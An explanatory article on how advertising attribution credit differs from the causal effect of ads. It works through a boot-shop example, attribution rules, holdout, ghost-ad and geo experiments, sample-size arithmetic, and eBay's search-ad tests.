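# Attributed credit and causal impact in automated decision systems

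## What is the difference between credit and causal effect?

In online advertising, a conversion is an action the advertiser wants from a user, such as a purchase or a sign-up. Attribution is the practice of assigning credit for a conversion to the ads that came before it. Users often see several ads before they convert, so an attribution rule, which may be a simple convention or a statistical model, divides the credit among them. Advertisers set budgets by this credit, and automated buying systems use it to learn how much to bid. The causal effect of an ad, by contrast, is the difference between what users do when they see the ad and what they would have done without it.

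A woman decides on Sunday to buy a $100 pair of hiking boots from a shop she knows. On Monday the shop's banner appears beside a news article she is reading. On Wednesday she types the shop's name into a search engine to check sizes and clicks the top result, which is an ad. On Friday she sees another of the shop's banners on a weather site, because the shop pays to show ads to people who have recently visited its pages (retargeting). That evening she buys the boots. She would have bought them even if the shop had never advertised, so the ads had no effect, yet the shop's reports will show a $100 sale earned by advertising.

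### How attribution rules divide one sale

The simplest rules require only the log of her path. Last click gives the whole $100 to Wednesday's search ad, the last one she clicked. Last view, which also counts ads that only appeared on her screen, gives it all to Friday's banner. A linear rule gives each ad a third. A position-based rule like the one in Search Engine Land's *Attribution vs. incrementality* gives 40% each to the first and last ads and 20% to the middle one.

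Google removed the linear and position-based rules from Google Analytics in November 2023 but kept last click. Google Analytics ignores direct visits, in which the user reaches the site without following a link, unless the path contains nothing else. Google's *Get started with attribution* explains that if a user goes from a display ad to social media to a paid search result, then returns directly to buy, last click gives the paid search all the credit. The rule therefore discards the direct visit, which is one of the few signs in the log that the customer may have needed no prompting.

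More elaborate rules start from a model that predicts how likely a user is to convert given the ads on the path. Suppose such a model, fitted to the shop's past traffic, predicts a 1% chance of purchase with no ads, 2% with Monday's banner alone, 5% with the search ad alone, and 3% with Friday's banner alone. It predicts 6% with Monday's banner and the search ad, 4% with the two banners, 9% with the search ad and Friday's banner, and 10% with all three. Together the ads are associated with nine extra percentage points, which the rule then divides among them.

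One method is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's output among its members. Three ads can join a path in six different orders, and an ad's Shapley value is the average rise in the predicted probability when it joins, taken over all six. The search ad adds four points in the three orders where it joins before Friday's banner and six points in the three where it joins after, so its value is five. The value is three for Friday's banner and one for Monday's. *DCRMTA* (2024), a paper on attribution with neural networks, applies this method, sets any negative value to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. For the boots, this gives about $56 to the search ad, $33 to Friday's banner and $11 to Monday's.

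"Data-driven attribution" is the commercial name for rules that take their weights from a fitted model like this one. Google's older description, *Data-driven attribution methodology*, applied the Shapley value to clicks on search ads. A later paper from Google researchers, *A Time To Event Framework For Multi-touch Attribution* (Shender, Nasiri Amini and colleagues, 2020), instead removes the ads one at a time, beginning with the last, and credits each with the resulting fall in the user's estimated conversion rate. Its model also uses the time since each ad, so an ad seen an hour ago can count for more than one seen a month ago. In the example above, removing Friday's banner lowers the predicted rate from 10% to 6%, removing the search ad lowers it to 2%, and removing Monday's banner lowers it to 1%. The search ad and Friday's banner therefore receive four points each. This differs from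 the Shapley result because two of the points arise only when these ads are combined. The Shapley value splits those two points evenly, while backward removal credits both to the later ad.

| Rule | What it takes as input | Monday's banner | Search ad | Friday's banner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last click | Clicks on the path, in order | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Last view | Ads shown on the path, in order | $0 | $0 | $100 |
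| Linear | List of ads on the path | $33 | $33 | $33 |
| Shapley value | Predicted conversion for every subset of the ads | $11 | $56 | $33 |
| Data-driven, by backward removal | Predicted conversion as ads drop off the path, with their timing | $11 | $44 | $44 |
| True effect | Her behaviour with and without each ad | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The amounts are rounded. The five rules give five different answers, but each distributes the full price of the boots. This is partly an accounting convention. In *A Causal Framework for Digital Attribution*, Kelly, Vaver and Koehler list what advertisers expect of an attribution report: credits must add up to the total number of conversions, no credit may be negative, and paths without a conversion receive nothing. They then consider the extreme case in which ads influence no one. A report that meets these expectations would still divide every sale among the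 ads. Because credit cannot be negative, the report also cannot show that an ad puts customers off.

An attribution rule can reserve some credit for sales that would have happened without ads. Shender and colleagues give two ways to turn points into shares. Dividing by the nine points associated with the ads gives the ads credit for every conversion, while dividing by all ten leaves a tenth of the credit to the baseline. Reserving that tenth helps little when the predictions are wrong. In the boots example, $90 still goes to ads that did nothing.

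Nobody observed what this woman would have done in a week without ads, so the model's 1% comes from other people whose paths contained none. The problem is that most of those people were not about to buy boots. She typed the shop's name because she wanted the boots, and that desire led to both the ad click and the purchase. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Shender and colleagues make the same point with someone who searches for "sneakers". That person is more likely than others to buy sneakers, but the search probably didn't create the wish to buy them.

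Targeting makes this worse, because advertisers aim their ads at likely buyers. In *Causally Motivated Attribution for Online Advertising*, Dalessandro, Stitelman and colleagues (2012) give two conditions for estimating causal effects from path data. The analyst must have recorded everything that influences both who sees an ad and who converts, and every kind of user must have some chance of seeing the ad and some chance of not seeing it. They thought campaigns across several channels were highly likely to violate both conditions. In that case, they argued, analysts should treat the credits as measures of a channel's statistical importance.

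Some current systems improve on path data alone by also using randomised trials. Google says that the data-driven model in Analytics trains on such trials and compares users who were exposed to an ad with similar users in a "holdback group". *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also combines randomised trials with machine learning. Models of this sort draw on the behaviour of people who by chance did not see the ad, but they still predict from group averages and do not observe what any single buyer would otherwise have done. In Google's example, four ads lead to a 3% chance of conversion, which drops to 2% without the fourth. If those figures are causal, two out of three such sales would have happened without the fourth ad.

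### Potential outcomes, lift and return on ad spend

Kelly and colleagues define the causal effect using potential outcomes, the standard statistical framework. Each user has two potential outcomes, one if she sees the ad and one if she does not. Only one of them happens, so no one can directly observe the effect on an individual. For the woman with the boots, both outcomes are a purchase, so the effect is zero.

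For a group of similar users, write p1 for the probability of conversion if the ad appears and p0 for the probability if it does not. The baseline rate is p0. The lift is the difference:

lift = p1 − p0

An incremental conversion is one that would not have happened without the ad. The expected net number of incremental conversions is the number of users shown the ad multiplied by the lift. Estimating p0 requires a comparison group that resembles the exposed group in everything except the ad, so experimenters withhold the ad from people chosen at random.

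*Demystifying Incrementality in Commerce Media* (2025), a September leaflet from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an advertising industry association, and its counterpart IAB Europe, states that attribution methods "assign credit, not causality". The two associations published joint guidelines on 3 November 2025 that put simple attribution across several ads in their weakest class of evidence. The guidelines' definition of incrementality, reproduced in PPC Land's *IAB releases measurement framework for commerce media campaigns* (2025), refers to "additional business outcomes directly driven by a campaign or tactic" and compares them with the results the business would have had with no marketing.

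Suppose a shop spends $50,000 to show an ad to 100,000 people. Of these, 2,000 (2%) buy boots at $100, but 1,600 (1.6%) would have bought them without the ad, so only 400 sales are incremental. Under a last-view rule, the campaign gets credit for all 2,000 sales if no other advertiser shows the buyers a later ad. The ratio of credited to incremental sales is then 5.

The same ratio carries over to return on ad spend (ROAS), a common industry measure. Chain Store Age's *Looking beyond lift testing* describes its usual form in retail media as ad-attributed sales divided by spend. Here that is $200,000 / $50,000, or 4. Incremental return on ad spend (iROAS) divides only the additional revenue by spend, which gives $40,000 / $50,000, or 0.8.

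Whether the campaign makes money depends on the profit per sale. *Incrementality Bidding & Attribution*, by Netflix researchers Lewis and Wong (2018), says an advertiser should never pay more for an ad than the ad contributes to gross profit. If each pair of boots earns $40 before advertising costs, the credited sales suggest $80,000 of profit on $50,000 of spending, a gain of $30,000. But the incremental sales bring in only $16,000, so the campaign has lost $34,000. The shop paid $25 for each credited sale, which is below its $40 margin, but $125 for each incremental sale.

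Lewis and Wong use "lift" to mean the effect as a fraction of the baseline, which would be 25% in this example. They advise against basing decisions on lift, because 1,000 extra sales are worth the same whether the baseline is 1,000 sales or 10,000.

### When credit is too low

The same campaign can also look worse than it is. Suppose the shop switches to last-click attribution, and only 300 of the 2,000 buyers had clicked the ad. Credited conversions fall from 2,000 to 300, below the 400 that the ad caused, and the credited return drops to 0.6, even though the ad and the customers haven't changed. The 300 need not all be among the 400, since some people who clicked would have bought anyway, and some who bought because of the ad never clicked it.

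This second kind of buyer can account for much of an ad's effect. In *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015) describe a North American retailer that advertised on Yahoo in 2007 but withheld the ads from a random subset of its customers. They estimated that 93% of the effect on sales occurred in the retailer's physical shops and 78% came from people who saw the ads but never clicked. A report that required a click and counted only online purchases would have missed nearly all of the effect. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the plain comparison between the two groups was too noisy to rule out an effect of zero, and the researchers needed further assumptions about how customers' purchases change over time to get a clearer estimate.

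More recently, the measurement firm Measured has claimed that platform reports can understate the incremental value of YouTube ads by as much as four times (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining incrementality*). Rijo adds that credited return normally exceeds incremental return, with retargeting and ads on a brand's own name as the standard examples. Reports for a single account can therefore overstate some channels and understate others, so an advertiser cannot correct them by subtracting the same percentage from every channel.

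### How automated ad buying turns credit into training data

Credit is more than a reporting problem because software also uses the reports, and most ad buying now runs through software. The process begins when a user opens a page or types a search. Under real-time bidding, which emerged in 2009, that visit sets off an auction for the ad space on the screen. An exchange sends many advertisers a bid request with details of the user, the context and the auction, as *Generative Auto-Bidding in Large-Scale Competitive Auctions via Diffusion Completer-Aligner* (2025) describes. Companies such as Google, Meta, Amazon and LinkedIn run in-house versions for their own pages, according to *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025).

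Next, a model predicts how likely this user is to convert if the ad appears, and the software turns the prediction into a bid. Advertisers used to enter bids by hand, for instance one for each group of keywords. With automated bidding, the advertiser sets a goal and constraints, such as the most conversions for a given budget, and an algorithm calculates a separate bid for each auction, as *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024) explains. In the simplest version, the bid is the predicted probability of a conversion multiplied by its value. If the model gives the woman with the boots a 10% chance of buying on Friday, and a sale earns $40, then showing her the banner seems worth up to $4, although by Lewis and Wong's condition it is worth nothing.

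According to Lewis and Wong, a bidding system must handle more than ten billion auctions a day, compute each bid in less than ten milliseconds, and use a model that the operator can update several times an hour.

If the bid wins, the ad appears and the system waits for a conversion. Shender and colleagues point out that if an ad ran at ten in the morning and the user has bought nothing by six in the evening, the system should record only that there was no conversion in the first eight hours, since she may still buy tomorrow. If she does buy, the attribution rule determines which ads get credit. Google's *About attribution models* tells advertisers that the attribution model they select also changes how automated strategies optimise their bids, and Google's *About data-driven attribution* says the data-driven model is the default for most types of conversion.

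A practical reason for using credit in this role is that a bidding system needs to evaluate each ad within hours or days, while experiments are slow, expensive and noisy. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) describes experiments as essential causal anchors but too sparse to replace attribution in daily operation, so it uses them to correct the credits.

Finally, the credited conversion is added to the data, along with details of the user, the ad and the auction, as the label the next version of the model learns from. These records usually lack outcomes for similar users who weren't shown the ad. In their 2015 chapter, Lewis and colleagues noted that bidders on ad exchanges could track outcomes only for auctions they had won. A system that learns from such records can estimate p1 from the users who saw its ads, but it has no data on p0 unless someone withholds ads from similar users and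 records what they do.

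## How do holdout and regional experiments measure what an ad causes?

An advertising experiment randomly divides people into a holdout group, which doesn't get the ad, and a treatment group, which can see it as usual.

Random choice matters because it breaks the link between wanting a product and seeing an ad for it. A woman who has already decided to buy boots is as likely to be in the holdout as anyone else. With enough people, the two groups contain nearly the same share of decided buyers and of every other kind of customer, including kinds that nobody recorded. The holdout's conversion rate is therefore an estimate of p0 for the treatment group. Small chance differences between the groups remain, but they shrink as the groups grow, and the standard error of the estimate shows their likely size.

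### Intention to treat

Chalasani, Buchalter and colleagues, in *Counterfactual-based Incrementality Measurement in a Digital Ad-Buying Platform*, describe a method from MediaMath, a company that bids on ad space for advertisers. MediaMath assigned people to treatment and holdout groups before bidding. The simplest experiment would assign them after winning each auction, but the advertiser would then waste money on ad space for the holdout group. When people are assigned before bidding, however, many in the treatment group never see the ad because a rival bids more for the space.

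It is safer to compare everyone assigned to the treatment group with everyone assigned to the holdout, including treatment-group users the advertiser lost to rival bidders. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat comparison, after clinical trials that count patients under the drug they were assigned even if they never took it. Rivals presumably bid most for the users they expect to respond, so the users an advertiser wins differ from the ones it loses, and dropping the lost users would skew the comparison.

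Suppose the boot shop from the earlier example assigns 500,000 people to each group, and its ad reaches 100,000 people in the treatment group.

| | Treatment group | Holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by the 100,000 who see the ad, or would have seen it | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Purchases by the other 400,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| All purchases | 4,000 (0.80%) | 3,600 (0.72%) |

The shop can't separate the first two rows for the holdout, because it doesn't know which of those people would have seen the ad. It knows only the totals, which differ by 0.08 percentage points. But the whole difference must come from the fifth of the treatment group who saw the ad, so the shop can divide by that share:

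effect on those exposed = effect on everyone assigned / share exposed = 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4 points

This matches the true lift, 2.0% minus 1.6%. If the shop had compared people in the treatment group who saw the ad with those who didn't, it would have found 2.0% against 0.5%, a difference almost four times the true lift. The division is valid as long as nobody in the holdout sees the ad and group assignment doesn't affect people who don't see it.

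An intention-to-treat test is cheap to run but noisy, because the 400,000 unexposed people in each group add random variation and no information about the ad. In this example, the shop would need about twice as many people as it would if it could identify the right 100,000 in the holdout. Dividing by the share exposed doesn't help, since it magnifies the error as much as the effect. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016) note in *Ghost Ads* that the share exposed can be 3% or less when experimenters have no list of eligible people and must count everyone who was online.

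### Public-service ads

Experimenters can identify the people in the holdout who would have seen the ad by showing the holdout a different ad in the same places. They often use a charity's ad, known as a public-service announcement, and compare the people who saw it with the people who saw the advertiser's ad. They can also discard every purchase a person made before first seeing either ad. Johnson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which these steps made the estimate 31% more precise, equivalent to more than doubling the sample.

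Someone has to pay for the charity's ads, and the advertiser, platform and charity have to coordinate. Only 8 of 25 experiments at Yahoo used charity ads.

A more serious problem is that modern platforms choose an audience for each ad. Johnson and colleagues imagine a test for Christian Louboutin, a maker of expensive shoes, in which the holdout sees ads for a sea turtle rescue. The platform learns from clicks that people who visit fashion sites like the shoes and people who visit nature sites like the turtles, so it shows the shoe ad mostly to the first group and the turtle ad mostly to the second. The fashion fans would have bought more Louboutin shoes anyway, so the comparison mixes the effect of the ad with the effect of the platform's choice of audience. Comparing two versions of the same company's ad has the same problem.

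The charity's ad also creates an artificial baseline. If Louboutin stopped advertising, a rival shoe company might take some of the space and win customers. A charity ad doesn't compete for those customers, so a test that uses one can miss the value an ad has in keeping competitors off the page.

### Ghost ads

Johnson and colleagues proposed a method that avoids these problems by recording when people in the holdout would have seen the ad. When someone in the holdout opens a page, the platform runs its normal auction without the advertiser and shows the winning ad. It also runs a simulated auction that includes the advertiser. If the advertiser wins the simulation, the platform logs a "ghost ad", which the user never sees. The experimenter can then compare people who saw the real ad with people who have a logged ghost ad. The advertiser doesn't have to buy ad space for the holdout, and people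 in it see whatever would have filled the page without the campaign, including competitors' ads.

The website that receives an ad may still reject it, for instance because the bid is below a secret minimum price. The platform can observe such rejections for real ads but not for ghost ads. Google therefore uses "predicted ghost ads". It runs the simulated auction for both groups and compares the people for whom the advertiser was the predicted winner. It then divides the difference between the groups by the share of these people in the treatment group who actually saw the ad. This is the same correction as in the intention-to-treat example, but the share is now close to one (99.9% in the experiment that Johnson and colleagues report).

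The researchers studied an online sports retailer's retargeting campaign over two weeks in winter 2014. They followed 396,793 people in the treatment group and 169,584 in the holdout, all with at least one predicted ad. In the treatment group, 9,409 people bought something, compared with 8,393 in the holdout after scaling it to the same size. The purchase rate was 2.37% in the treatment group (p1) and 2.12% in the holdout (p0). The ads thus produced about 1,016 additional buyers, a rise of 12.1%, but about 89% of buyers in the treatment group would have been expected to buy anyway.

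The researchers also ran an intention-to-treat analysis of the same experiment. Its sales estimate had 17 times the variance, so a test of that kind would have needed roughly 17 times as many people to be as precise.

With ghost ads, only the first ad is fully comparable between the groups, because a person who sees it and then visits the shop may receive more ads, while anyone who buys stops receiving them. Researchers therefore can't compare people in the two groups who have the same number of logged ads. The method also requires access to the auction, so companies such as MediaMath that only submit bids can't use it. Even Google, which controls its platform, spent three years building the system.

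In *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017) used that system to analyse 432 experiments on Google's display network, with an average of four million users each. The median campaign raised site visits by 17% and conversions by 8%.

### Geo experiments

An advertiser that can't randomise users can often still choose where its ads appear. *Advertising Incrementality Measurement Using Controlled Geo-Experiments* (2020) recommends varying spending by region because closed ad networks rarely let advertisers assign individual users to groups. Regional tests can also count purchases in physical shops, and companies including eBay have used them to test search ads.

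*Measuring Ad Effectiveness Using Geo Experiments*, a 2011 paper by Google researchers Vaver and Koehler, set out the standard design for regional experiments. The experimenter first divides a country into regions where they can target ads and track ad spending and sales. In the United States, these may be the 210 television markets defined by the research company Nielsen. Postal codes are generally too small, because people often cross their borders and ad systems can't locate users precisely enough.

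Next, the experimenter assigns regions at random. New York has so many more sales than a small rural market that an unlucky draw could put most of the sales in either the treated or the untreated regions. Vaver and Koehler therefore rank regions by past sales, divide them into small groups with similar sales, and randomly choose one region from each group for treatment. They found that this reduces the margin of error by about 10%.

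The test begins with a period when all regions run the same campaigns. Spending then rises or falls in the treatment regions only, and measurement continues for a while after spending returns to normal. In one example, additional clicks stopped on the same day as the additional spending, but additional shop sales continued because customers take time to decide and visit a store.

### Difference-in-differences

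The simplest way to analyse such a test is difference-in-differences, which compares how much sales changed in the two sets of regions. Suppose the boot shop starts advertising in only some regions, and records the average number of pairs sold per region in the month before and the month of the test.

| | Before | During | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with ads | 1,000 | 1,150 | +150 |
| Regions without ads | 900 | 990 | +90 |

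A comparison over time would credit the ads with 150 pairs, although some of that growth is due to the start of the hiking season. A comparison between regions during the test would give 160, although the regions with ads already sold more. Subtracting the second change from the first removes both errors:

(1,150 − 1,000) − (990 − 900) = 60 pairs per region

The calculation assumes that, without ads, sales would have risen by the same number of pairs everywhere. If they would instead have risen by the same percentage, the treatment regions would have reached 1,100 pairs without ads, and the effect is only 50 pairs. At $40 of profit per pair and $2,200 of advertising per region, the campaign makes $200 per region under the first assumption and loses $200 under the second. Randomising many regions makes the choice of assumption less important, because the two sets of regions then start from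 similar sales levels.

Vaver and Koehler let the data settle the question. Their model predicts sales in each region as

sales during the test = a + b × sales before + r × additional ad spending

where a and b capture seasonal change and r is the incremental return on ad spend. Fixing b at 1 gives difference-in-differences. They applied the model to an advertiser that ran its search ads in half of its regions, with clicks in place of sales. The response included clicks on the free search results, because some people who click an ad would otherwise have clicked the free link below it. Each additional click cost $3, while Google's ordinary report showed a cost of $2.40 per click. By that measure, about 80% of the paid clicks were incremental.

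### Matched markets and synthetic controls

Small countries may have too few regions for this model. *Estimating Ad Effectiveness using Geo Experiments in a Time-Based Regression Framework* (Wang and Vaver, 2017) addresses such cases, including "matched market tests", in which an advertiser picks regions that have behaved alike in the past. Wang and Vaver use the earlier period to estimate how sales in the treatment regions move with sales in the control regions, then use this relationship to predict what the treatment regions would have sold without the change.

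A synthetic control extends the idea to a single treated region by building a comparison from several others. Suppose the shop advertises only in Denver, where it usually sells 1,000 pairs a month. Portland sells 1,200 and Salt Lake City 700, so neither is a good match, but 60% of Portland's sales plus 40% of Salt Lake City's comes to 1,000. An analyst would choose weights that reproduce Denver's sales over many earlier months. If Portland then sells 1,300 pairs and Salt Lake City 750 during the campaign, the same weights give 1,080 for Denver without the ads. If Denver actually sells 1,150, the estimated effect of the ads is 70 pairs.

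Such an estimate depends on the old relationship continuing. If a rival's shop in Denver closes during the campaign, the additional sales will look like an effect of the ads. Randomisation across many regions protects against this, because local events are as likely to happen in regions that see the ads as in regions that don't. According to Rijo, the joint guidelines of IAB and IAB Europe rate the causal strength of experiments as "strong" and that of synthetic controls as "strong to moderate".

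If an advertiser has picked the regions where the ad runs, matching can also hide a bias, because its staff may have chosen markets where they expected sales to grow. Pairing similar regions and tossing a coin to decide which one in each pair gets the ad keeps the benefit of matching without this risk.

### Spillover between regions

Regional experiments can underestimate an ad's effect when people see the ad in one region and buy in another. Suppose ads add 60 sales in each treatment region, but a tenth of those buyers commute to a control region and buy there. With equal numbers of treatment and control regions, sales rise by 54 per treatment region and 6 per control region. The measured difference is 48, which is 20% too low, because each commuter's purchase is missing from the treatment total and added to the control total.

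Larger regions reduce spillover but leave fewer units to randomise. Google's *Set up Conversion Lift based on geography* describes an algorithm that groups smaller places into "Google Marketing Areas" that people seldom travel between, while keeping enough areas for a reliable test.

### How many people an experiment needs

The power of an experiment is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. For two equal groups, a common approximation for the number of people needed in each is

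n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p0 × (1 − p0) / (p1 − p0)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring an effect where none exists, and the 0.84 to 80% power. Suppose 1% of people buy without the ad and the ad raises this by 5%, to 1.05%. Then

n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0005² ≈ 620,000

A more exact calculation, which allows for slightly more variation in the treatment group, gives 637,000. Because the calculation squares the lift, halving the lift to 2.5% would raise the requirement to about 2.5 million people per group.

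The formula also shows how much dilution increases the sample a test needs. If the ad reaches only a fifth of the people assigned and everyone has the same baseline rate, the average effect across the whole group is one fifth of the effect on the people reached. An intention-to-treat test then needs 25 times as many people, or 15.5 million per group. A test with ghost ads needs only 3.1 million people assigned to each group, since a fifth of them gives the required 620,000 who saw the ad or would have seen it.

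This formula doesn't apply to geo experiments, where sales within a region rise and fall together. Vaver and Koehler instead predict the margin of error from sales records from before the test. They randomly assign regions many times, calculate the margin of error each assignment would have produced, and take the average. In their example, the prediction was close to the margin they later obtained.

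### Why returns are so hard to measure

Advertisers usually want to know whether an ad paid for itself, which takes far more data than showing that it had any effect. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 large experiments by American retailers and brokerages, which had spent $2.8 million on the ads. They calculated return as profit after advertising costs, divided by those costs, so an ad with no effect returns −100%. The median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

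The working version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), explains this with a typical retail campaign. The ads cost 14 cents per person. Over two weeks the average customer spends $7, but most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation is $75. With a 50% profit margin, a 25% return requires the ads to raise sales by 35 cents per person. The expected t-statistic, which is the effect divided by its standard error, is

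t = √(n / 2) × 0.35 / 75

With a million people in each group, the t-statistic is 3.3, enough to show that the ads probably had an effect. With 100,000 in each group, it is about 1.0, and the test would miss the effect 74% of the time.

The ads must raise sales by 28 cents per person to break even, so a campaign that returns 25% raises sales by only 7 cents more per person than one that breaks even. At 80% power, detecting a 35-cent increase takes about 720,000 people per group. Distinguishing a 35-cent increase from a 28-cent one takes 25 times as many, or about 18 million per group.

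Lewis and Rao calculated that only three of 25 advertising experiments were large enough to reliably tell a 50% return from breaking even. None could tell a 10% return from breaking even, and the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to do so. The advertisers were mostly large, established companies, and Lewis and Rao caution that the results may not apply to small firms or new products. The experiments also weren't designed to be as precise as possible.

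Better design can lower the cost of a precise experiment. The sports retailer in the ghost-ad experiment spent only $30,500 and found a clear effect on sales, although its customers' spending was about as variable as in the Yahoo experiments. Johnson and colleagues estimate that it could have achieved the same precision for about $5,000 by showing twice as many ads per person to far fewer people, if doubling the ads doubles the effect.

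Although the ads clearly increased sales, their return remained uncertain. They brought in $109,693 of additional sales, an incremental return on ad spend of 3.6, and the standard error implies a 95% range from about 1.6 to 5.6. At a 40% profit margin, the retailer would have lost money at the bottom of this range and earned more than twice its spending at the top.

The same arithmetic shows why comparisons without randomisation are risky. If people who see an ad would have spent 35 cents more than other people without seeing it, that difference is as large as the effect of a successful campaign.

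### Google's Conversion Lift

Google's Conversion Lift tool runs these experiments in two versions, one that assigns users and another that assigns regions. An older Google help page described a control group of people who would have seen the ad but instead saw the next one in the auction, as in the ghost-ad method. Google's *Understand your Conversion Lift based on users measurement data* says the tool compares all conversions in the two groups without applying attribution rules.

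Such tests used to require a budget of close to $100,000, according to PPC Land's *Google lowers incrementality testing threshold to $5,000 for advertisers* (2025). Google first announced the $5,000 minimum in May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts incrementality testing budget requirements to $5,000 minimum* (2025). The current rules for user-based tests, in Google's *Set up Conversion Lift based on users*, set minimums of $5,000 in campaign budget and 1,000 observed conversions. Google's *Set up Conversion Lift measurement* recommends at least 3,000 conversions for campaigns bought through Display & Video 360, Google's tool for larger buyers.

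With a total of 1,000 conversions across two equal groups, the smallest rise that a conventional test with 80% power can detect is about 19%. Google's benchmark is looser, since it advises advertisers to aim for 90% certainty that the ads had a positive effect, but it still requires a rise of about 14%. The median rise in the 432 display experiments was 8%, below both thresholds.

Google was able to lower the minimum because it switched from conventional to Bayesian statistics during 2025. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a range of effects that seem plausible before the test, and updates it with the new data. Google's *About Bayesian methodology in Conversion Lift* says that the prior draws on earlier campaigns and accounts for the campaign type and the kind of product. The tool reports an interval that has an 80% probability of containing the true lift, given the data and the prior.

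The prior can strongly affect the result of a small test. Suppose past campaigns suggest a rise in conversions of 8%, give or take 5 points, and a new test finds 2%, give or take 10. The test alone would give a 58% probability that the ads helped. Combining the two with the usual formula for normal distributions gives an estimate of 6.8% and a probability of 94%. Almost all of that confidence comes from other campaigns. If the test's margin were 2 points instead of 10, the combined estimate would fall to 2.8%. Google says its method relies primarily on data from the test, but an advertiser with only $5,000 to spend should want to know how much the prior contributed.

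To get a clearer result, Google also recommends running tests for at least 14 days, because shorter ones can understate the effect by up to 17% when customers take a long time to buy. It also suggests measuring earlier steps such as page views, which usually show a higher lift. For example, the sports retailer's ads raised the number of visitors by 27% but the number of buyers by only 12%. The larger effect on visitors is easier to detect, but it can't show whether the ads paid for themselves.

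### When user identifiers are missing

All user-level experiments need to link each purchase to the buyer's assigned group. This is difficult when people use several devices or delete cookies, the small files that let websites recognise a browser. Chalasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the average American consumer owns nearly four connected devices. If an experiment assigns each device separately, the same person can be in both groups. In the extreme case, if everyone sees ads on a phone and buys on a laptop, the laptop's group is unrelated to whether its owner saw the ad, so the measured effect is zero even if the ad works well.

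A click on a Google ad carries a code that can later link the click to a sale. Advertisers use these codes for attribution, but people in the holdout have no ad to click, so an experiment that relied on the codes would count sales only in the treatment group. Google therefore requires data such as email addresses, which it receives in scrambled form and can match for both groups. Where it can't link conversions directly, it uses statistical modelling instead.

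Even with a method that works for both groups, some purchases go unmatched. Suppose the true conversion rates are 1.1% with the ad and 1.0% without it. If the system matches 60% of purchases in each group, the measured lift falls from 0.10 to 0.06 percentage points, but the relative increase is still 10%. If it matches 60% in the holdout group and only 55% in the treatment group, the measured effect almost disappears. If it matches 65% in the treatment group instead, the measured increase is about 19%. More data won't correct the error caused by unequal match rates.

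Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Privacy-Robust Incrementality Measurement for Advertising Systems under Signal Loss*, propose calculating the lift under every plausible level of data loss. They accept a claim that an ad worked only if it holds across the whole range, and call the case unresolved if the range includes both success and failure. They also allow for privacy systems that hide small groups or add random noise to reported totals. They tested this on two public datasets from randomised experiments, one with two million rows of advertising data and the other with 64,000 rows from an email campaign. The complete data showed a positive effect in both, but every case they tested was unresolved once they simulated the losses and allowed for noise and sampling error.

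Geo experiments avoid most of these difficulties because they need only the total sales in each region. Google's regional version of Conversion Lift adds up conversions by area without attributing them to ads, and it accepts a company's own sales records. Think with Google's *Incrementality testing* notes that such tests don't depend on cookies. But Google's *Understand your Conversion Lift based on geography measurement data* says that they typically require a higher budget than tests on users.

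## How far do attribution and statistical models miss the measured effect?

In 2012 eBay stopped some of its search ads to see what it would lose. Search ads are links that appear with a search engine's unpaid results, and the advertiser pays only when someone clicks. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) describes these experiments, which the three ran as economists at eBay.

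### Ads on eBay's own name

Many companies buy ads on searches for their own name. Someone who types "macys" into Google sees an ad for Macy's and, directly below it, an unpaid link to the same page. Macy's pays Google only if she clicks the ad.

In March 2012 eBay stopped buying ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine for searches that contained its name, such as "ebay shoes". Clicks from Microsoft's engine to eBay then fell by 5.6%, but most of that fall was seasonal. Using Google, where the ads were still running, as a comparison, Blake and colleagues estimated a loss of only 0.5%.

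The eBay study describes unpaid results as recovering 99.5% of the lost clicks, but 99.5% is the share of all clicks, paid and unpaid, that eBay kept. The missing 0.5% came to about 1.5% of the paid clicks, so unpaid links replaced roughly 98.5% of them. The 99.5% estimate has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the loss could be more than a tenth of the paid clicks.

Later tests suggested the same thing. When eBay stopped the ads on Google in July 2012, its total traffic from Google fell by 3%, though there was no comparison group to correct for seasonal changes. In January 2013 it stopped them in eight of Germany's 16 states, chosen at random, and found no measurable change in sales, but the test had too few regions to detect a small effect.

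People who search for "ebay" already want to visit the site, like the woman who typed the boot shop's name, and that intent is the confounder in both cases.

### Sixty days without other search ads

eBay bid on more than 100 million keywords and keyword combinations, such as "cell phone" and "used gibson les paul". Someone looking for a used guitar may not know that eBay has one, so an ad could bring in a new sale.

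To measure this, eBay stopped its non-brand ads on Google for 60 days in 68 of the 210 US television markets, which made up about 30% of its US traffic. An algorithm picked these markets from a random shortlist so that their past sales tracked those in the comparison regions. The choice was therefore not purely random, but Blake and colleagues found no difference in sales trends between the two groups before the test.

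eBay's attribution rule credited an ad with everything a user bought within 24 hours of clicking it. In the regions without ads, credited sales fell by more than 72%. They would have fallen to zero if Google and eBay could locate every user correctly. Total sales hardly moved. Using difference-in-differences, Blake and colleagues estimated that the ads had been adding 0.66% to sales, with a 95% range from about −0.4% to 1.7%.

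To see what a conventional analysis would have shown, they then regressed revenue on ad spending across regions and days, using data from before the test.

| Method | Revenue gain from 10% more spending | Return on investment |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | 9% | 4,173% |
| Regression with controls for region and date | 1.3% | 1,632% |
| Experiment | 0.02% | −63% (95% range −124% to −3%) |

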